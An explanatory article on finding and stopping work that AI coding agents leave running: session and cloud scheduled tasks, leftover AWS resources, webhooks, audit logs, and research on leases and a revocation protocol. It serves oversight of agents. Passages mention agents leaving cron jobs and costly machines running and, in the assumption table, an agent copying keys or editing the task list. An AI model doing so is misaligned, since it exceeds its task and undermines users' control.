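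All four kinds of task normally stop firing when the agent session ends. Moving the session to the background keeps loops and running shell commands going without a terminal, but monitors, which are scripts that feed their output to the model, stop. Anthropic explains that a separate program, the supervisor, runs these background sessions. It normally shuts one down after about an hour if the work is finished and nobody has the session open. But a pending scheduled task counts as work, so a forgotten loop keeps its session running. Background sessions send a notification only when they need input, so a loop that runs smoothly sends none. The command `claude agents` shows all background sessions on the machine.

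After a resume, a restored task skips the runs it missed and waits for the next one due. Anthropic also delays most recurring tasks by up to half their interval or 30 minutes, whichever is shorter, so that users' tasks don't all run at once. A short wait, such as the 200 seconds in Li and colleagues' resume experiment, may therefore end before a working task has run.

Soldani marks two points as unverified. In August 2026 the documentation included a statement, since removed, that starting a new conversation with `/clear` removed the session's tasks. Anthropic's sources also conflict on what happens when a run of a self-paced loop ends without scheduling another. According to the documentation, the loop makes one more attempt about 20 minutes later, but according to the release notes for version 2.1.319, it ends at once. In both cases, asking for the task list is safer than assuming nothing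 is scheduled.

Lists and files can also include tasks that will never run. In some configurations, Claude Code saves tasks in `.claude/scheduled_tasks.json` inside the project folder. If someone copies that file to another folder, sessions there list the tasks but don't run them. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON=1` turns off the session scheduler, so existing tasks stop running too.

### Desktop and cloud tasks

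Anthropic's Desktop and cloud tasks don't need an open agent session, so they can outlast the work they were meant for. The Scheduled page of the Desktop app lists both kinds. In a terminal, `/schedule list` shows the cloud tasks, including those created on the web or in the app.

Desktop tasks run only while the app is open and the computer is awake. According to Soldani, the app makes up for missed runs with a single run when the computer wakes, so a task set for 9 am may run at 11 pm. A task that doesn't run at its scheduled time may therefore still exist. Deleting a Desktop task leaves its prompt in a file on disk, so finding that file doesn't prove that the task still exists.

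A cloud task belongs to one person's account, and colleagues can't see it, even if it opens pull requests in a repository they share. Its commits carry that person's name. A cloud task can run at most once an hour, and Anthropic limits an account to 100 scheduled runs an hour. These limits slow how fast a forgotten task uses up the account's allowance, but they don't limit how long it continues, so an hourly task would run 8,760 times in a year.

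A user or an agent can also schedule Claude Code in the machine's own cron with `claude -p`, which runs one prompt and exits. That job appears in `crontab -l` but not in `CronList`.

### Scheduled tasks in other products

In Cline, another coding agent, scheduled agents run independently of any terminal and continue after Cline's processes restart. Cline's *Scheduling* describes a menu, opened with `cline schedule`, where users can manage schedules and see past runs. A forgotten Cline task lasts longer than one of Claude Code's session tasks would, but the user can find it without the original conversation.

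summon-claude, which lets people work with Claude through the chat service Slack, has a separate scheduler for each session. As summon-claude's *Cron & Tasks* explains, only the agent can create and manage the jobs, and there is no terminal or Slack command for doing so. The user has to ask the agent, which is inconvenient if the agent is the thing that has stopped responding. ToolRegistry Hub, a library of tools for agents, discards jobs when its process exits unless a developer sets `durable=True`, which saves them to a file.

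Springdrift includes the schedule in what the model receives at the start of every cycle, with pending and overdue jobs marked, so the agent doesn't have to remember to ask for it. But the list comes from Springdrift's own scheduler and wouldn't include a job the agent had added to the system's cron table. Brady reports on one agent with one operator over 23 days, so it is still unclear whether agents leave fewer jobs behind when they see the schedule every cycle.

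### The five-minute line over nine days

If the agent's cron line runs 12 times an hour and nobody removes it for nine days, it will run 2,592 times, assuming the machine stays on. Cron doesn't make up for missed runs, so on a laptop that is awake for ten hours a day the total would be 1,080.

If each check takes two seconds, 2,592 runs take about 86 minutes in total, which few people would notice. If the line started an agent with `claude -p` and each run used 10,000 tokens, the runs would use about 26 million tokens in total. Cron also doesn't wait for one run to finish before starting the next, so if every check hung, the machine would gain 288 stuck processes a day.

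Cron mails a job's output to the crontab's owner, so a check that prints something could produce 2,592 messages. But many personal machines have no mail system set up, and an agent may well have sent the output to a file.

An end date would have limited the damage, but the five time fields don't include a year. A line restricted to 7 and 8 October would run again on those dates next year. Debian's manual suggests putting a date test in the command for schedules that the fields can't express. A line that should stop working after 24 hours could be:

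`*/5 * * * * [ $(date +\%Y\%m\%d\%H\%M) -lt 202610081200 ] && /home/user/check-build.sh`

The backslashes are necessary because cron turns a plain percent sign into a line break. With this test, the script runs about 288 times. Cron still starts a shell for each of the other 2,304 runs, but the shell exits because the date has passed. The line also stays in the table until somebody deletes it. Some schedulers make it easier to end a job on a set date. A systemd timer can include a year in its schedule, and Amazon's EventBridge Scheduler accepts an end date.

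A lease, which is permission to run that expires unless renewed, would have ended the checks sooner. The cron line could run the script only if a file had changed within the past hour, and the harness could update that file every few minutes while the task was active. In the example, the user types "stop" after an hour, when the script has run about 12 times. If the harness then stops updating the file, the script can run at most 12 more times, for a total of about 24 instead of 2,592.

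The harness would have to renew the lease only while the task is active, because it stays open after a stop order and would otherwise keep renewing. If the harness crashes, the renewals stop automatically. They also stop if the user closes the harness for the night, so a check that should run until morning needs an end date instead.

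## How leftover cloud resources and webhooks are found

A cloud provider lists machines by account and location, not by the task they were created for. To find the test machine from the example, the user has to know which account and location to check and how to recognise the agent's machine among the others.

### How a cloud machine differs from a process

According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*, AWS starts charging for a virtual machine rented through its EC2 service when the machine enters the "running" state. AWS then bills by the second, with a one-minute minimum, even if the machine is idle and nobody connects to it. At an assumed price of ten cents an hour, a forgotten test machine costs $21.60 over nine days and $876 over a year.

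Terminating an AWS machine deletes it permanently. AWS doesn't charge for computing on a stopped machine, but it still charges for the disks, and the machine can start again at any time. If an agent connects to a machine and runs `shutdown`, AWS by default stops the machine rather than terminating it, so the user may see it as switched off while the disk charges continue.

An Auto Scaling group is a rule that keeps a set number of machines running. According to AWS's *Health checks for instances in an Auto Scaling group*, the group replaces any machine that disappears, even one a user terminated by hand, so terminating a machine is much like killing one run of a cron job. To get rid of the machines, the user has to delete the group or set its minimum and desired size to zero. AWS tags each machine in a group with `aws:autoscaling:groupName`, so the user can easily check for a group before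 terminating anything.

### What a terminated machine leaves behind

Some parts of a machine are separate resources with their own charges. The table combines AWS's *How instance termination works* with AWS's *Why was I charged for Amazon EC2 after I terminated all my instances?*

| Resource | What happens by default when the machine terminates |
|---|---|
| Main disk, attached at launch | AWS deletes it |
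| Extra disk, attached at launch from the command line | AWS deletes it |
| Extra disk, attached at launch from the web console | It stays, and charges continue |
| Any disk attached after launch | It stays, and charges continue |
| Elastic IP address (a reserved public address) | AWS detaches it, and charges continue until the user releases it |
| Snapshot (a saved copy of a disk) | It stays, and charges continue |

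Agents mostly work from the command line, so the disks they request at launch are usually deleted when the machine is terminated. A disk that an agent adds partway through a task, perhaps because the first one filled up, remains. AWS's page on machine states gives a simpler rule: every disk except the main one remains by default. Checking each disk's `DeleteOnTermination` setting is safer than relying on either rule.

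`aws ec2 describe-volumes --filters Name=status,Values=available` lists disks that aren't attached to any machine, and `aws ec2 describe-addresses` lists reserved IP addresses. Someone may have kept an unattached disk for its data, so it isn't necessarily a leftover.

### Tagging a task's resources

A tag is a key and a value attached to a cloud resource. It does for a cloud machine what the environment marker did for a process, with the advantage that the provider stores it and can search for it. Using the identifier from the earlier examples, a harness could set up tagging on AWS like this:

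1. **Choose an identifier.** The harness gives the task an identifier, `7f3a`, and saves it with the conversation.
2. **Tag at creation.** The command that launches the machine includes `--tag-specifications 'ResourceType=instance,Tags=[{Key=agent-task,Value=7f3a}]'`. This tags only the machine. The disk needs a second entry with `ResourceType=volume`, or it will have no tag when it outlives the machine.
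3. **Refuse untagged requests.** An administrator adds a policy that denies a launch if the `agent-task` tag is missing.
4. **Search each Region.** AWS divides its data centres into Regions, each with its own records. `aws resourcegroupstaggingapi get-resources --tag-filters Key=agent-task,Values=7f3a --region us-east-1` searches one of them.
5. **Repeat for each account.** The search covers only the account whose credentials the user supplies. Five accounts with 17 Regions each need 85 searches.

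Without the third step, nothing ensures that the agent tags what it creates. AWS's *Example SCPs for tagging resources* shows how to enforce tagging with a service control policy (SCP), which sets limits for whole accounts in an organisation. The example denies the launch of a machine or its disks if the request lacks a named tag. A user with a single account can put the same condition in an ordinary permission policy on the agent's role, which also avoids blocking people's own untagged launches.

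The example covers only two actions, launching a machine and creating a stored secret, so an agent could still create an untagged load balancer, or create a disk separately and attach it later. Each additional type of resource needs its own line. The example also blocks some legitimate requests. CloudFormation, which the DN42 agent used, creates a secret before tagging it, so AWS would reject the request to create it.

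The policy also accepts any tag value, so a machine tagged `agent-task=test` would be allowed, and a search for `7f3a` would miss it. AWS has a separate feature, tag policies, for checking values, but AWS's *Enforce tagging consistency* warns that its basic rules don't stop anyone from creating a resource with no tag. An organisation that wants both checks therefore needs both kinds of policy. A fixed list of allowed values is impractical for task identifiers because each task has a new one. The harness could instead attach the identifier to the agent's temporary credentials, and the policy could require the tag to match it. A further rule can stop the agent from changing or deleting the tag.

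### Resources that a tag search misses

Some cloud resources can't be tagged. On AWS, these include DNS records, which connect a name to an address, and subscriptions that forward notifications to a web address. These subscriptions work much like webhooks and are as easy to forget. An agent can tag the DNS zone or notification topic that contains the records or subscriptions, but that doesn't help if the zone or topic existed before the task.

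Other resources have tags that the search doesn't cover. AWS's *Welcome*, the opening page of the tagging service's reference, says that the search returns an empty response for Auto Scaling groups and doesn't support IAM users and roles, the identities under which people and programs act. The missing Auto Scaling groups are the more serious gap for leftovers, because a user who searches for `7f3a` can find a machine and terminate it without seeing the group, which then launches another. The replacement may not have the tag, because a group copies its tags to new machines only if it is configured to. `aws autoscaling describe-auto-scaling-groups` lists the groups.

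The search in step 4 also omits resources that have never had a tag, according to AWS's *GetResources* documentation. Tag compliance reports omit them too, because AWS doesn't count a resource that has never had a tag as noncompliant (*Best practices for using tag policies*). A report could therefore list no noncompliant resources while dozens of untagged machines are running.

A lost tag is slightly easier to trace. If someone removes `agent-task` from a machine, a search for that tag no longer finds the machine, but an unfiltered search still returns everything that once had a tag and lists the machine with an empty tag set.

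A script can also miss resources if it stops at the first batch of fewer than 100. The search returns at most 100 resources at a time, but a batch can be smaller even when more results remain. The script should continue until AWS returns an empty continuation token.

AWS recommends finding untagged resources with the query `tag:none` in Resource Explorer, a separate search service. It can search all Regions at once from the one Region where the user has set up a combined index. Searches from other Regions return only local resources. An organisation can also set up Resource Explorer to search across all its accounts.

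Resource Explorer searches an index, so its results lag behind. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting Resource Explorer search issues*, a new resource takes a few minutes to appear, and the first indexing of an account takes up to 36 hours. The same page lists 17 resource types that can't be filtered by tag, and a free-text search returns at most 1,000 results. A user without full permissions may get partial results, which leave out untagged resources created before October 2025, according to AWS's *Understanding the immediate resource discovery experience*. This omission matters little here, because an untagged machine that an agent created last week would still appear. Resource types that Resource Explorer doesn't support don't appear, whatever the user's permissions.

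### Audit logs and borrowed credentials

Users can find untagged resources through an audit log. AWS's log, CloudTrail, records requests to create, change and delete resources, along with each request's time, source network address and the identity that made it. Entries usually arrive within minutes, and AWS keeps them for 90 days by default. A user who looks up `RunInstances`, the request that launches machines, gets the identifier of each new machine and can check which ones still exist. Like the tag search, this lookup covers one Region at a time.

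The log is much less useful if the agent works with its user's credentials, as a coding agent on a laptop often does. The agent runs the same `aws` program as the user, with the same key and from the same network address, so the identity field described in AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* would be the same for both. If the agent launched a machine at 14:05, the log would show that the user did. The only way to tell which of them sent the request is to compare the log with the agent's own record of commands.

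An administrator can trace most leftover resources to the agent that created them by giving the agent its own role. AWS requires a session name whenever a role is assumed, so if the harness uses `agent-7f3a`, that name appears in the log beside every request the agent makes. The administrator has to set this up in advance, but it also works for resource types that can't be tagged.

AWS's own MCP servers add two labels, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, to every request they pass on from an agent. AWS says that permission policies can use these labels to treat an agent's requests differently from a person's. If the agent signed in through a browser, AWS also attaches a session identifier that links its requests. Requests that the agent makes from a shell, such as with `aws ec2 run-instances`, get neither the labels nor the identifier.

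Replacement machines are hard to trace even when an agent has its own role. The agent created the Auto Scaling group, but each replacement launch appears in the log under the Auto Scaling service's identity. Someone searching the log for `agent-7f3a` has to find the request that created the group, then trace the replacements from the group.

### Terraform, Kubernetes and Azure

Some tools record what belongs together as they create it, which makes a later search unnecessary as long as everything went through the tool.

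Terraform creates cloud resources from configuration files and keeps a state file that links each item in the configuration to the real resource. `terraform state list` prints the items, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file, including anything other people now depend on. A machine the agent created with a direct `aws` command isn't in the file.

The state file is also easy to lose. By default Terraform saves it in the working folder, and agents often work in temporary folders that the harness deletes afterwards. The machines keep running, and a later `terraform apply` from the same configuration would create a second set. A stop order can also leave just one machine out of the state file. If the harness sends Terraform a SIGKILL while AWS is creating a machine, AWS may finish creating it without Terraform recording it. Storing the state remotely prevents the loss of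 the file but not the missing record.

Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster of machines, records an object's owner in the object itself. To run three copies of a web server, an agent normally creates an object called a Deployment. The Deployment creates a ReplicaSet, which creates three pods, the units that hold the containers. Each pod has an owner reference to the ReplicaSet, which has one to the Deployment. A user who finds an unfamiliar pod can follow these references up to the Deployment and delete it, and Kubernetes then removes the rest. If the user deleted only the pod, the ReplicaSet would replace it.

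Owner references show which object created another, so the chain of references stops at the Deployment and doesn't lead to the agent. A harness can extend the chain by creating one small object for each task and making it the owner of everything the agent creates. This works only within a namespace, a named section of the cluster. Giving each task its own namespace is simpler, since deleting the namespace deletes what is in it. In both cases, a disk outside the cluster can remain if Kubernetes is set to retain it.

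Resource groups in Microsoft Azure are the closest cloud equivalent to a cgroup. Every resource in an Azure subscription, with a few exceptions such as permissions, must belong to one resource group. If the harness creates a group named `agent-7f3a` and lets the agent create resources only there, `az resource list -g agent-7f3a` lists them and `az group delete --name agent-7f3a` deletes them, including disks and addresses, without relying on tags. But the agent may need to change something in an existing group, such as a shared database server. A database it adds to that server will remain after the agent's own group is deleted.

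### The bill

Billing records include any resource that costs money, regardless of its type, its Region or who created it. AWS suggests using the bill to find forgotten machines. On the Bills page, the user opens the entry for Virtual Private Cloud, the networking service, and sees which Regions have charges. A charge in a Region the user never chose is a strong hint of a forgotten machine.

To check for untagged resources, AWS also describes grouping costs by a tag and comparing the sum of the tagged costs with the total. If the account spent $500 last month and the tagged costs come to $430, then $70 of the spending has no tag. The difference doesn't identify the untagged resources, and it can include charges such as tax and support, which never have a tag.

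AWS updates its cost figures only about once a day, though, and the DN42 agent ran up its $6,531 in roughly that time. A budget alert relies on the same figures, so it would have arrived too late to prevent most of that charge. For a machine at ten cents an hour, a day's delay costs only $2.40.

| Inventory | What it finds | How late | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service's own list, such as `aws ec2 describe-instances` | Every machine in one Region of one account | Seconds | Other services, Regions and accounts |
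| Tag search | Tagged resources of most types in one Region of one account | AWS gives no figure | Untagged resources, Auto Scaling groups, IAM users and roles |
| Resource Explorer | Tagged and untagged resources, across Regions if set up | Minutes; up to 36 hours at first | Unsupported types |
| Tag compliance report for an organisation | Resources whose tags break a rule | Up to 48 hours | Resources that never had a tag |
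| CloudTrail | Who created what, and when | Minutes | Anything older than 90 days by default; the difference between agent and user if they share credentials |
| Terraform state | What Terraform created | None | Everything created by other means |
| Kubernetes owner references | Which object created another | None | Who created the first object |
| Azure resource group | Everything in the group | Seconds | Changes the agent made in other groups |
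| Billing records | Anything that costs money | About a day | Free resources, and those within a free allowance |

If the harness can give the agent its own role and a tag policy, a tag search can find most resources and CloudTrail can be used to find the rest. A user who looks for leftovers later, with no tags and shared credentials, would do best to use the bill to find the Regions, then list the machines, disks, addresses and Auto Scaling groups in each. Cloud schedulers need a separate check, because a schedule that starts a machine once a month costs almost nothing between runs.

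### Idle timeouts and explicit closing

Finding leftovers matters less if the provider eventually removes them. Ordinary EC2 machines have no time limit, but several newer services for hosting agents do. In *Held While Waiting*, Sreenivasa (2026) measured the effect of this limit on one of them, AWS's Bedrock AgentCore. AgentCore gives each conversation its own small virtual machine and reserves it until the client, the program that opened the conversation, closes the conversation. If the client never does, AgentCore by default takes the machine back after 15 minutes without activity. Microsoft's equivalent, Foundry hosted agents, has the same default.

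Sreenivasa ran agents on a public benchmark of customer-service tasks, where conversations lasted 33 seconds on average. Without an explicit close, each virtual machine stayed reserved for 933 seconds, including 900 seconds (about 96%) after the work had finished. In a simulation based on these conversations, with about 1,000 in progress at any moment, clients that closed promptly held 1,008 virtual machines, while clients that relied on the timeout held 28,432.

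Leaving conversations open reduces capacity more than it raises the bill. AgentCore doesn't charge for an idle processor. It does charge for memory, though its newer version reduces that charge after two minutes of idleness. But each reserved machine counts toward a limit, which is at most 5,000 by default. Under that limit, a service can start about 150 new conversations per second if its clients close their old ones, but only about 5 if it waits for the timeout.

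The 28-fold difference depends on how short the conversations are. The benchmark uses a simulated customer who answers at once. If a person took ten minutes over a conversation, the same timeout would hold the machine for 25 minutes instead of 10, a 2.5-fold difference. Sreenivasa makes the same point about human pauses. The simulation also measures what a customer reserves, which differs from what AWS spends because a provider can pack many idle virtual machines onto one computer. Sreenivasa works for AWS but did the study independently, with personal funds and public information.

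A client can close a conversation with a single request, so closing is the better way to end one that finishes normally. A timeout covers the cases where closing fails because the client crashes, loses its connection or has a bug. If clients close 95% of their 33-second conversations and leave the rest to the 15-minute timeout, the average reservation is 33 + 0.05 × 900 = 78 seconds. A timeout alone would have to be 45 seconds to give the same average, and many users would lose their session while reading an answer.

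An idle timeout is a kind of lease that activity renews. It works well for conversations, where silence usually means nobody is there, but less well for long jobs, because a platform that measures idleness by incoming messages could end a test run that is still working. For an ordinary EC2 machine, a harness can instead set a fixed lifetime by launching the machine with `--instance-initiated-shutdown-behavior terminate` and a startup script that runs `shutdown -h +240`. After four hours the machine shuts itself down and AWS terminates it, even if the harness has crashed. Without the first option, AWS would only stop the machine and keep charging for its disk. A reboot cancels the pending shutdown, so the time limit isn't guaranteed.

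### Listing webhooks

The webhook in the example doesn't appear in any of these inventories because it costs nothing and webhooks usually have no field for a tag. The user has to check each service the agent had credentials for separately. These might include a code host, a chat service and a payment provider, each with its own settings page.

On GitHub, `gh api repos/OWNER/REPO/hooks` lists a repository's webhooks for anyone with administrator rights. Organisation webhooks are listed separately. Each entry gives the address that receives the messages, the events that trigger them and the creation date, which is useful and which a cron line lacks. The entry doesn't show who created the webhook, and if the agent used its user's token, an audit log would list the user as the creator.

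A harness can make up for the missing tag by putting the identifier in the webhook's URL, for example `https://example.org/hook?agent-task=7f3a`. Most receivers ignore the extra parameter, and the service shows it wherever it lists the webhook. The harness can also save the webhook's ID, which GitHub returns at creation, and use it to delete the webhook later without a search.

Delivery records show whether a webhook is in use. GitHub lists a webhook's recent deliveries with the time and the receiver's response code, and it keeps a similar list for GitHub Apps, which are integrations with their own identity. Successful deliveries mean that something is still receiving them. On a quiet repository, an empty list is only weak evidence that the webhook is unused, because there may have been no events to report.

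### When the receiver is gone

If the webhook's address pointed to the cloud test machine and the user has terminated that machine, the webhook stays registered on GitHub. At each push, GitHub tries to deliver its message, gets no response and records a failure. Some services, including GitLab, eventually disable a webhook that keeps failing, but this may take many failures.

Failed deliveries are mostly harmless, but delivery to the wrong receiver is worse. When a machine terminates, its public address returns to AWS's pool, and AWS may give it to another customer. If the webhook used that address over an unencrypted connection, the new holder would receive the commit messages from every push, with the names and email addresses of the people who wrote them. An encrypted connection normally prevents this, because the new holder has no certificate for the original name. But if a DNS record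 still points that name at the old address, the new holder can probably obtain one. The same can happen with the temporary public addresses that developers use to make a server on their laptop reachable.

On some services, a receiver can trigger the webhook's removal. The GitLab feature request *Delete webhooks for revoked OAuth app* cites the project-management service Trello, which deletes a webhook when the receiver responds with the code 410 ("gone"). A receiver that has disappeared can't send that response, so this helps only if someone shuts the receiver down in an orderly way.

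### Whether revoking the agent's token removes the webhook

Revoking an agent's token usually doesn't stop a webhook the agent created, because the service doesn't need the token to send the webhook's messages. On GitHub, a webhook that an agent created with a user's personal token belongs to the repository and remains after the user revokes the token.

Revoking a GitHub App's authorisation evidently leaves its webhook in place, since GitHub introduced a webhook message in 2018 that tells an app when a user has revoked its authorisation (GitHub, 2018). Before that, an app might keep sending requests with the revoked token and get an error each time. Uninstalling the app from a repository is a separate step that does stop messages about that repository.

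The GitLab request describes the same gap for apps that connect through OAuth, a standard that lets users grant a program access without sharing a password. Its author wanted GitLab to delete an app's webhooks when the user revokes the app's access, because otherwise the receiver keeps getting messages for people who have left. GitLab may have closed the gap since then.

Some vendors tell customers to remove an integration from both of the systems it connects. For example, Observe, which makes monitoring software, tells users in *Uninstall the GitHub app* to delete the token in Observe and the webhook in GitHub.

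It is safer to delete the webhook first, then revoke the token, and finally give up the address that received the messages. Revoking the token first can leave the user to find webhooks by hand, because the agent can no longer list or delete the ones it created.

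## When one can say that nothing is left running

A user may check the process table, the cron tables, the cloud account and the repository's webhooks, find nothing, and still be wrong to conclude that nothing is running. One of the task's machines may have been unreachable during the search, or a request that the agent sent just before it was stopped may create a machine a second after the user looked. Researchers have studied this problem since around 1980, first for programs that run across several computers and recently for AI agents.

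### Orphaned calls between computers

A remote procedure call lets a program on one computer run code on another and wait for the result. Nelson (1981), in *Remote Procedure Call*, examined what happens when the calling computer crashes during the call. The other computer keeps working although nobody is waiting for the result, and Nelson calls this work an orphan. It differs from a Unix orphan, which has lost its parent process, in that the lost caller was on another machine and may be several calls up the chain. If a laptop calls a build server, which calls a test machine, and the laptop then crashes, the calls on both other machines are orphans.

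Nelson's first remedy is extermination. Each computer keeps a list on disk of the computers it has called. When it restarts after a crash, it sends each of them an order to abort the work they were doing for it, and they forward the order to any computers they called in turn. A computer has to add a name to its list before it sends the call, because if it called first and crashed before adding the name, it would leave an orphan that isn't on any list. An outdated name only results in an extra message. A harness could likewise record a cloud machine before requesting it.

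Extermination fails when a computer is down or cut off from the network. If the laptop can't reach the build server, it can't check whether the test machine has stopped, and it may wait forever.

Expiration works without any messages. Each call carries a time limit that applies to all the work it starts, and every computer aborts expired work by its own clock. The clocks must agree to within a known margin, and a limit that is too short ends work that somebody still wants. The caller also has to wait before it can be sure that nothing is left running. If a limit can lie up to *E* in the future, each computer looks for expired work once every *E*, and the clocks differ by at most *s*, the wait is 2*E* + *s*. With limits of ten minutes and clocks within a minute of each other, the wait is 21 minutes. Nelson therefore suggests trying extermination first and waiting for expiration only if extermination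 fails.

Reincarnation needs no synchronized clocks. It divides the network's history into numbered epochs, and every message carries its sender's epoch. When extermination fails, the caller declares a new epoch. Any computer that receives a message from a later epoch than its own aborts all the work it is doing for others, then refuses calls from earlier epochs. This aborts a lot of legitimate work. In Nelson's example of eight computers and eleven calls, one crash causes all eleven calls to be aborted, although five had nothing to do with the crashed computer. A gentler version checks whether each caller is still running and aborts only the orphans, but the checks spread through the whole network.

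Both versions of reincarnation also give a weaker guarantee. An orphan keeps running on any computer that the new epoch hasn't reached, and is guaranteed only to end before that computer starts new work for the same caller.

Nelson had not implemented any of these methods, but the same choices come up when a user stops an agent. Sending a stop request to everything on a task list is a form of extermination, and it fails when a service doesn't respond. A cloud machine that shuts itself down after four hours uses expiration.

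### Leases and how long to wait

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) developed a time limit that the holder can renew, for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. A computer that fetches a file also gets a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which the server lets nobody change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change, without having to reach the computer.

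The holder has to stop relying on the lease slightly early, because the grant takes time to arrive and the two clocks may differ:

usable time = max(0, *t* − *d* − *ε*)

Here *t* is the time the server granted, *d* is the delay in sending and processing the message, and *ε* is an allowance for clock error. The holder gives up *d* and *ε* from its own usable time so that the server can rely on the full period.

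Short leases reduce the wait after a failure but require more renewals. Gray and Cheriton modelled this with measurements from one system, V. A ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep the copies correct to 10% of the level without a lease, and longer leases reduced it only slightly more. An agent's leases could be much longer, since a user can usually tolerate a forgotten build check for an hour.

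Leases also help when the list of leases is lost. A server that restarts after a crash has to remember only the longest lease it ever granted, and can wait that long before allowing changes. Similarly, if a harness lost its task list but everything it had started held a lease of at most an hour, the user could conclude after an hour that no new work would start, without searching for leftover processes or jobs.

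That conclusion holds only for things that check their lease. The development server and the webhook in the example don't. If the cron line checks its lease only at the start of each run, a run that starts in the last minute of the lease can continue indefinitely.

### Idle processes and messages in transit

*Termination Detection*, part of an online text on distributed algorithms, gives the usual condition for saying that a computation spread over many machines has finished. Every process must be idle, waiting for a message, and every channel between processes must be empty. A channel is empty when the receiver has received as many messages as the sender has sent.

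One can say that nothing is left running only when every process is idle and no messages are still on their way. Suppose an agent asks a helper on another machine to run some tests, then becomes idle. Until the request arrives, the helper is idle as well, so both look finished even though the tests are about to start. Comparing the message counts would reveal the problem, since the agent has sent one message and the helper has received none. Both conditions must also hold at the same moment. If the user checks the helper first and the agent five seconds later, the helper may have started work in between.

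Once the condition is true, it stays true, because the theory assumes that only a message can wake an idle process and that only an active process can send one. The cron line doesn't fit this assumption. Suppose the server and the monitoring loop have ended. At 12:03 no process from the task is running and no message is in transit, so the task counts as finished. But at 12:05 the clock wakes cron and the next build check begins. The webhook doesn't fit either, because somebody outside the task triggers it with a push. A cgroup's "populated" flag has the same limitation because it shows only whether the group contains a live process now.

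A test for leftovers therefore has to count anything that can start work later, such as a cron job waiting for its next run, as unfinished.

### From idle processes to lost permission

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) account for scheduled jobs and webhooks by asking whether the permission behind a task can still cause anything to happen. They call the state in which it can't "root-scoped authorization quiescence". The root is the original grant of permission, such as the user's request to watch the build. A carrier is anything that can store, pass on or use that permission, including processes, credentials, queued messages, cron entries, webhooks and unfinished requests to a cloud provider.

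All the usual signs that a task has stopped can be misleading. For example, a task may have put a message in a queue and reserved something with an outside provider before the user cancels it. The user gets a confirmation, revokes the token, and sees the local process exit. But the queue still holds the message, so a worker on another machine can pick it up and turn the reservation into a real action.

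Their protocol has six steps:

1. **Retire the permission.** A ledger on disk holds a current epoch number for each root. A stop order, which Zhu and Wang call a cut, moves the root from, say, epoch 7 to epoch 8. From then on nobody can issue credentials or delegate work under epoch 7. The new number doesn't grant any permission by itself.
2. **Find the work that depends on it.** The system keeps a graph of outstanding obligations, which links each carrier to the permission it uses and to the work it came from.
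3. **Put up fences.** Each place where a request becomes a real action, called a sink, begins to refuse requests made under epoch 7.
4. **Account for handoffs.** Every piece of work passed from one system to another must have a recorded outcome.
5. **Collect signed statements.** Each system signs a statement about its own part, covering its fence, its remaining work and its handoffs.
6. **Combine the evidence.** The statements must all refer to the same cut and together cover every place on a list called the coverage manifest. A separate verifier checks the result.

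#### Fences

The first step alone doesn't stop work that already has permission. A worker's valid request to launch a machine will succeed until the cloud provider's own fence is in place. The sink records the fence and all requests in one ordered log, which shows whether each request came before or after the fence without comparing clocks on different systems. The sink rejects any request under epoch 7 that comes after the fence. An earlier request stands, but the sink must issue a receipt giving the log positions of both the request and the fence. Khan's gate for refusing late actions could serve as one such fence, and Zhu and Wang's protocol coordinates many of them.

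#### Work that has more than one permission

The graph also handles work that two tasks share. Suppose tasks A and B both use a test database, and permission from either is enough to keep it running. Zhu and Wang write the sufficient sets as {A} and {B}, and the graph records which one the database currently uses. If the user stops A, the database can continue only after the system switches it to B in a single step, without widening what it may do. If the database needs both permissions, the only sufficient set is {A, B}, and the database can't continue after the user stops A.

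Without this distinction, stopping A would either shut down a database that B still needs or let A's unfinished work continue under B's name. A development server that the user still has open could likewise keep running if the user gave new permission.

#### Handoffs

Each handoff has its own identifier, one record of sending and exactly one outcome: the receiver accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. A system that accepts a handoff includes the resulting work in its own statement. The cut freezes the list of handoffs sent. The verifier then checks that this list, the sending records and the outcomes all contain the same identifiers. Comparing only totals would be less reliable, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

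This step is necessary even if every system's report is true. One system can report that it has no work left because it has just sent its last message, while the receiver reports none because the message hasn't arrived.

#### The manifest and the verdicts

The coverage manifest lists every system, sink and type of channel through which the retired permission could act. Because it lists places, it can help find a cron line that nobody recorded, if the manifest includes the right cron table and somebody reads the whole table.

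The verifier returns one of three verdicts, which it considers in this order:

- **Not-Quiescent:** There is verified evidence of unfinished work, such as a live cron line or an action that a sink accepted after its fence. This verdict applies even if other evidence is missing.
- **Indeterminate:** Nothing is known to be open, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.
- **Quiescent:** Every place on the manifest has a fence and a complete scan, and all work and handoffs are accounted for.

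Only the third verdict, Quiescent, produces a certificate. A timeout, repeated attempts or the agent's assurance that it has stopped can't change either of the other verdicts to Quiescent.

Even a correct certificate doesn't guarantee that nothing is running. A process that can no longer reach any sink satisfies the definition even if it still uses memory and holds a port. It is harmless for Zhu and Wang's purposes, but the user may still want to kill it. The certificate also doesn't undo anything a sink accepted before its fence.

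### What the proof assumes

Zhu and Wang prove that a Quiescent verdict is correct if nine assumptions hold. Two more assumptions ensure that the protocol eventually reaches that verdict. The right-hand column illustrates how each assumption could fail in ordinary agent work.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| All new grants and delegations go through the ledger | The agent gives a subagent a copied key |
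| Nobody can forge the records | The agent edits the harness's task list |
| The ledger makes the cut in one step and never reverses it | Someone restores an old backup of the ledger |
| Every carrier has a record of the permission it uses | A build tool's background server has no recorded owner |
| Every sink can put up a fence and list what it accepted earlier | A scheduler has no way to refuse one task's jobs |
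| The manifest is complete | The agent can reach a second cloud account that nobody listed |
| Every handoff has an identifier and one outcome | The reply to a launch request gets lost |
| A switch to another permission happens in one step | The old permission remains usable after the switch |
| The records survive a crash | The harness keeps its task list only in memory |
| Missing evidence eventually arrives (progress only) | A provider never answers |
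| The remaining work is finite, and every handoff eventually has an outcome (progress only) | A message stays in a queue indefinitely |

If only the last two fail, the user never gets a certificate, so they can't get a false one. Failures among the first nine are more dangerous because some, such as an incomplete manifest, can go unnoticed. Others are visible to the verifier and lead to an Indeterminate verdict.

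### Seventeen tests on one machine

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on a ledger stored in a file, with a real worker process and a simulated sink. The worker's actions were harmless records, and the tests didn't contact any outside service.

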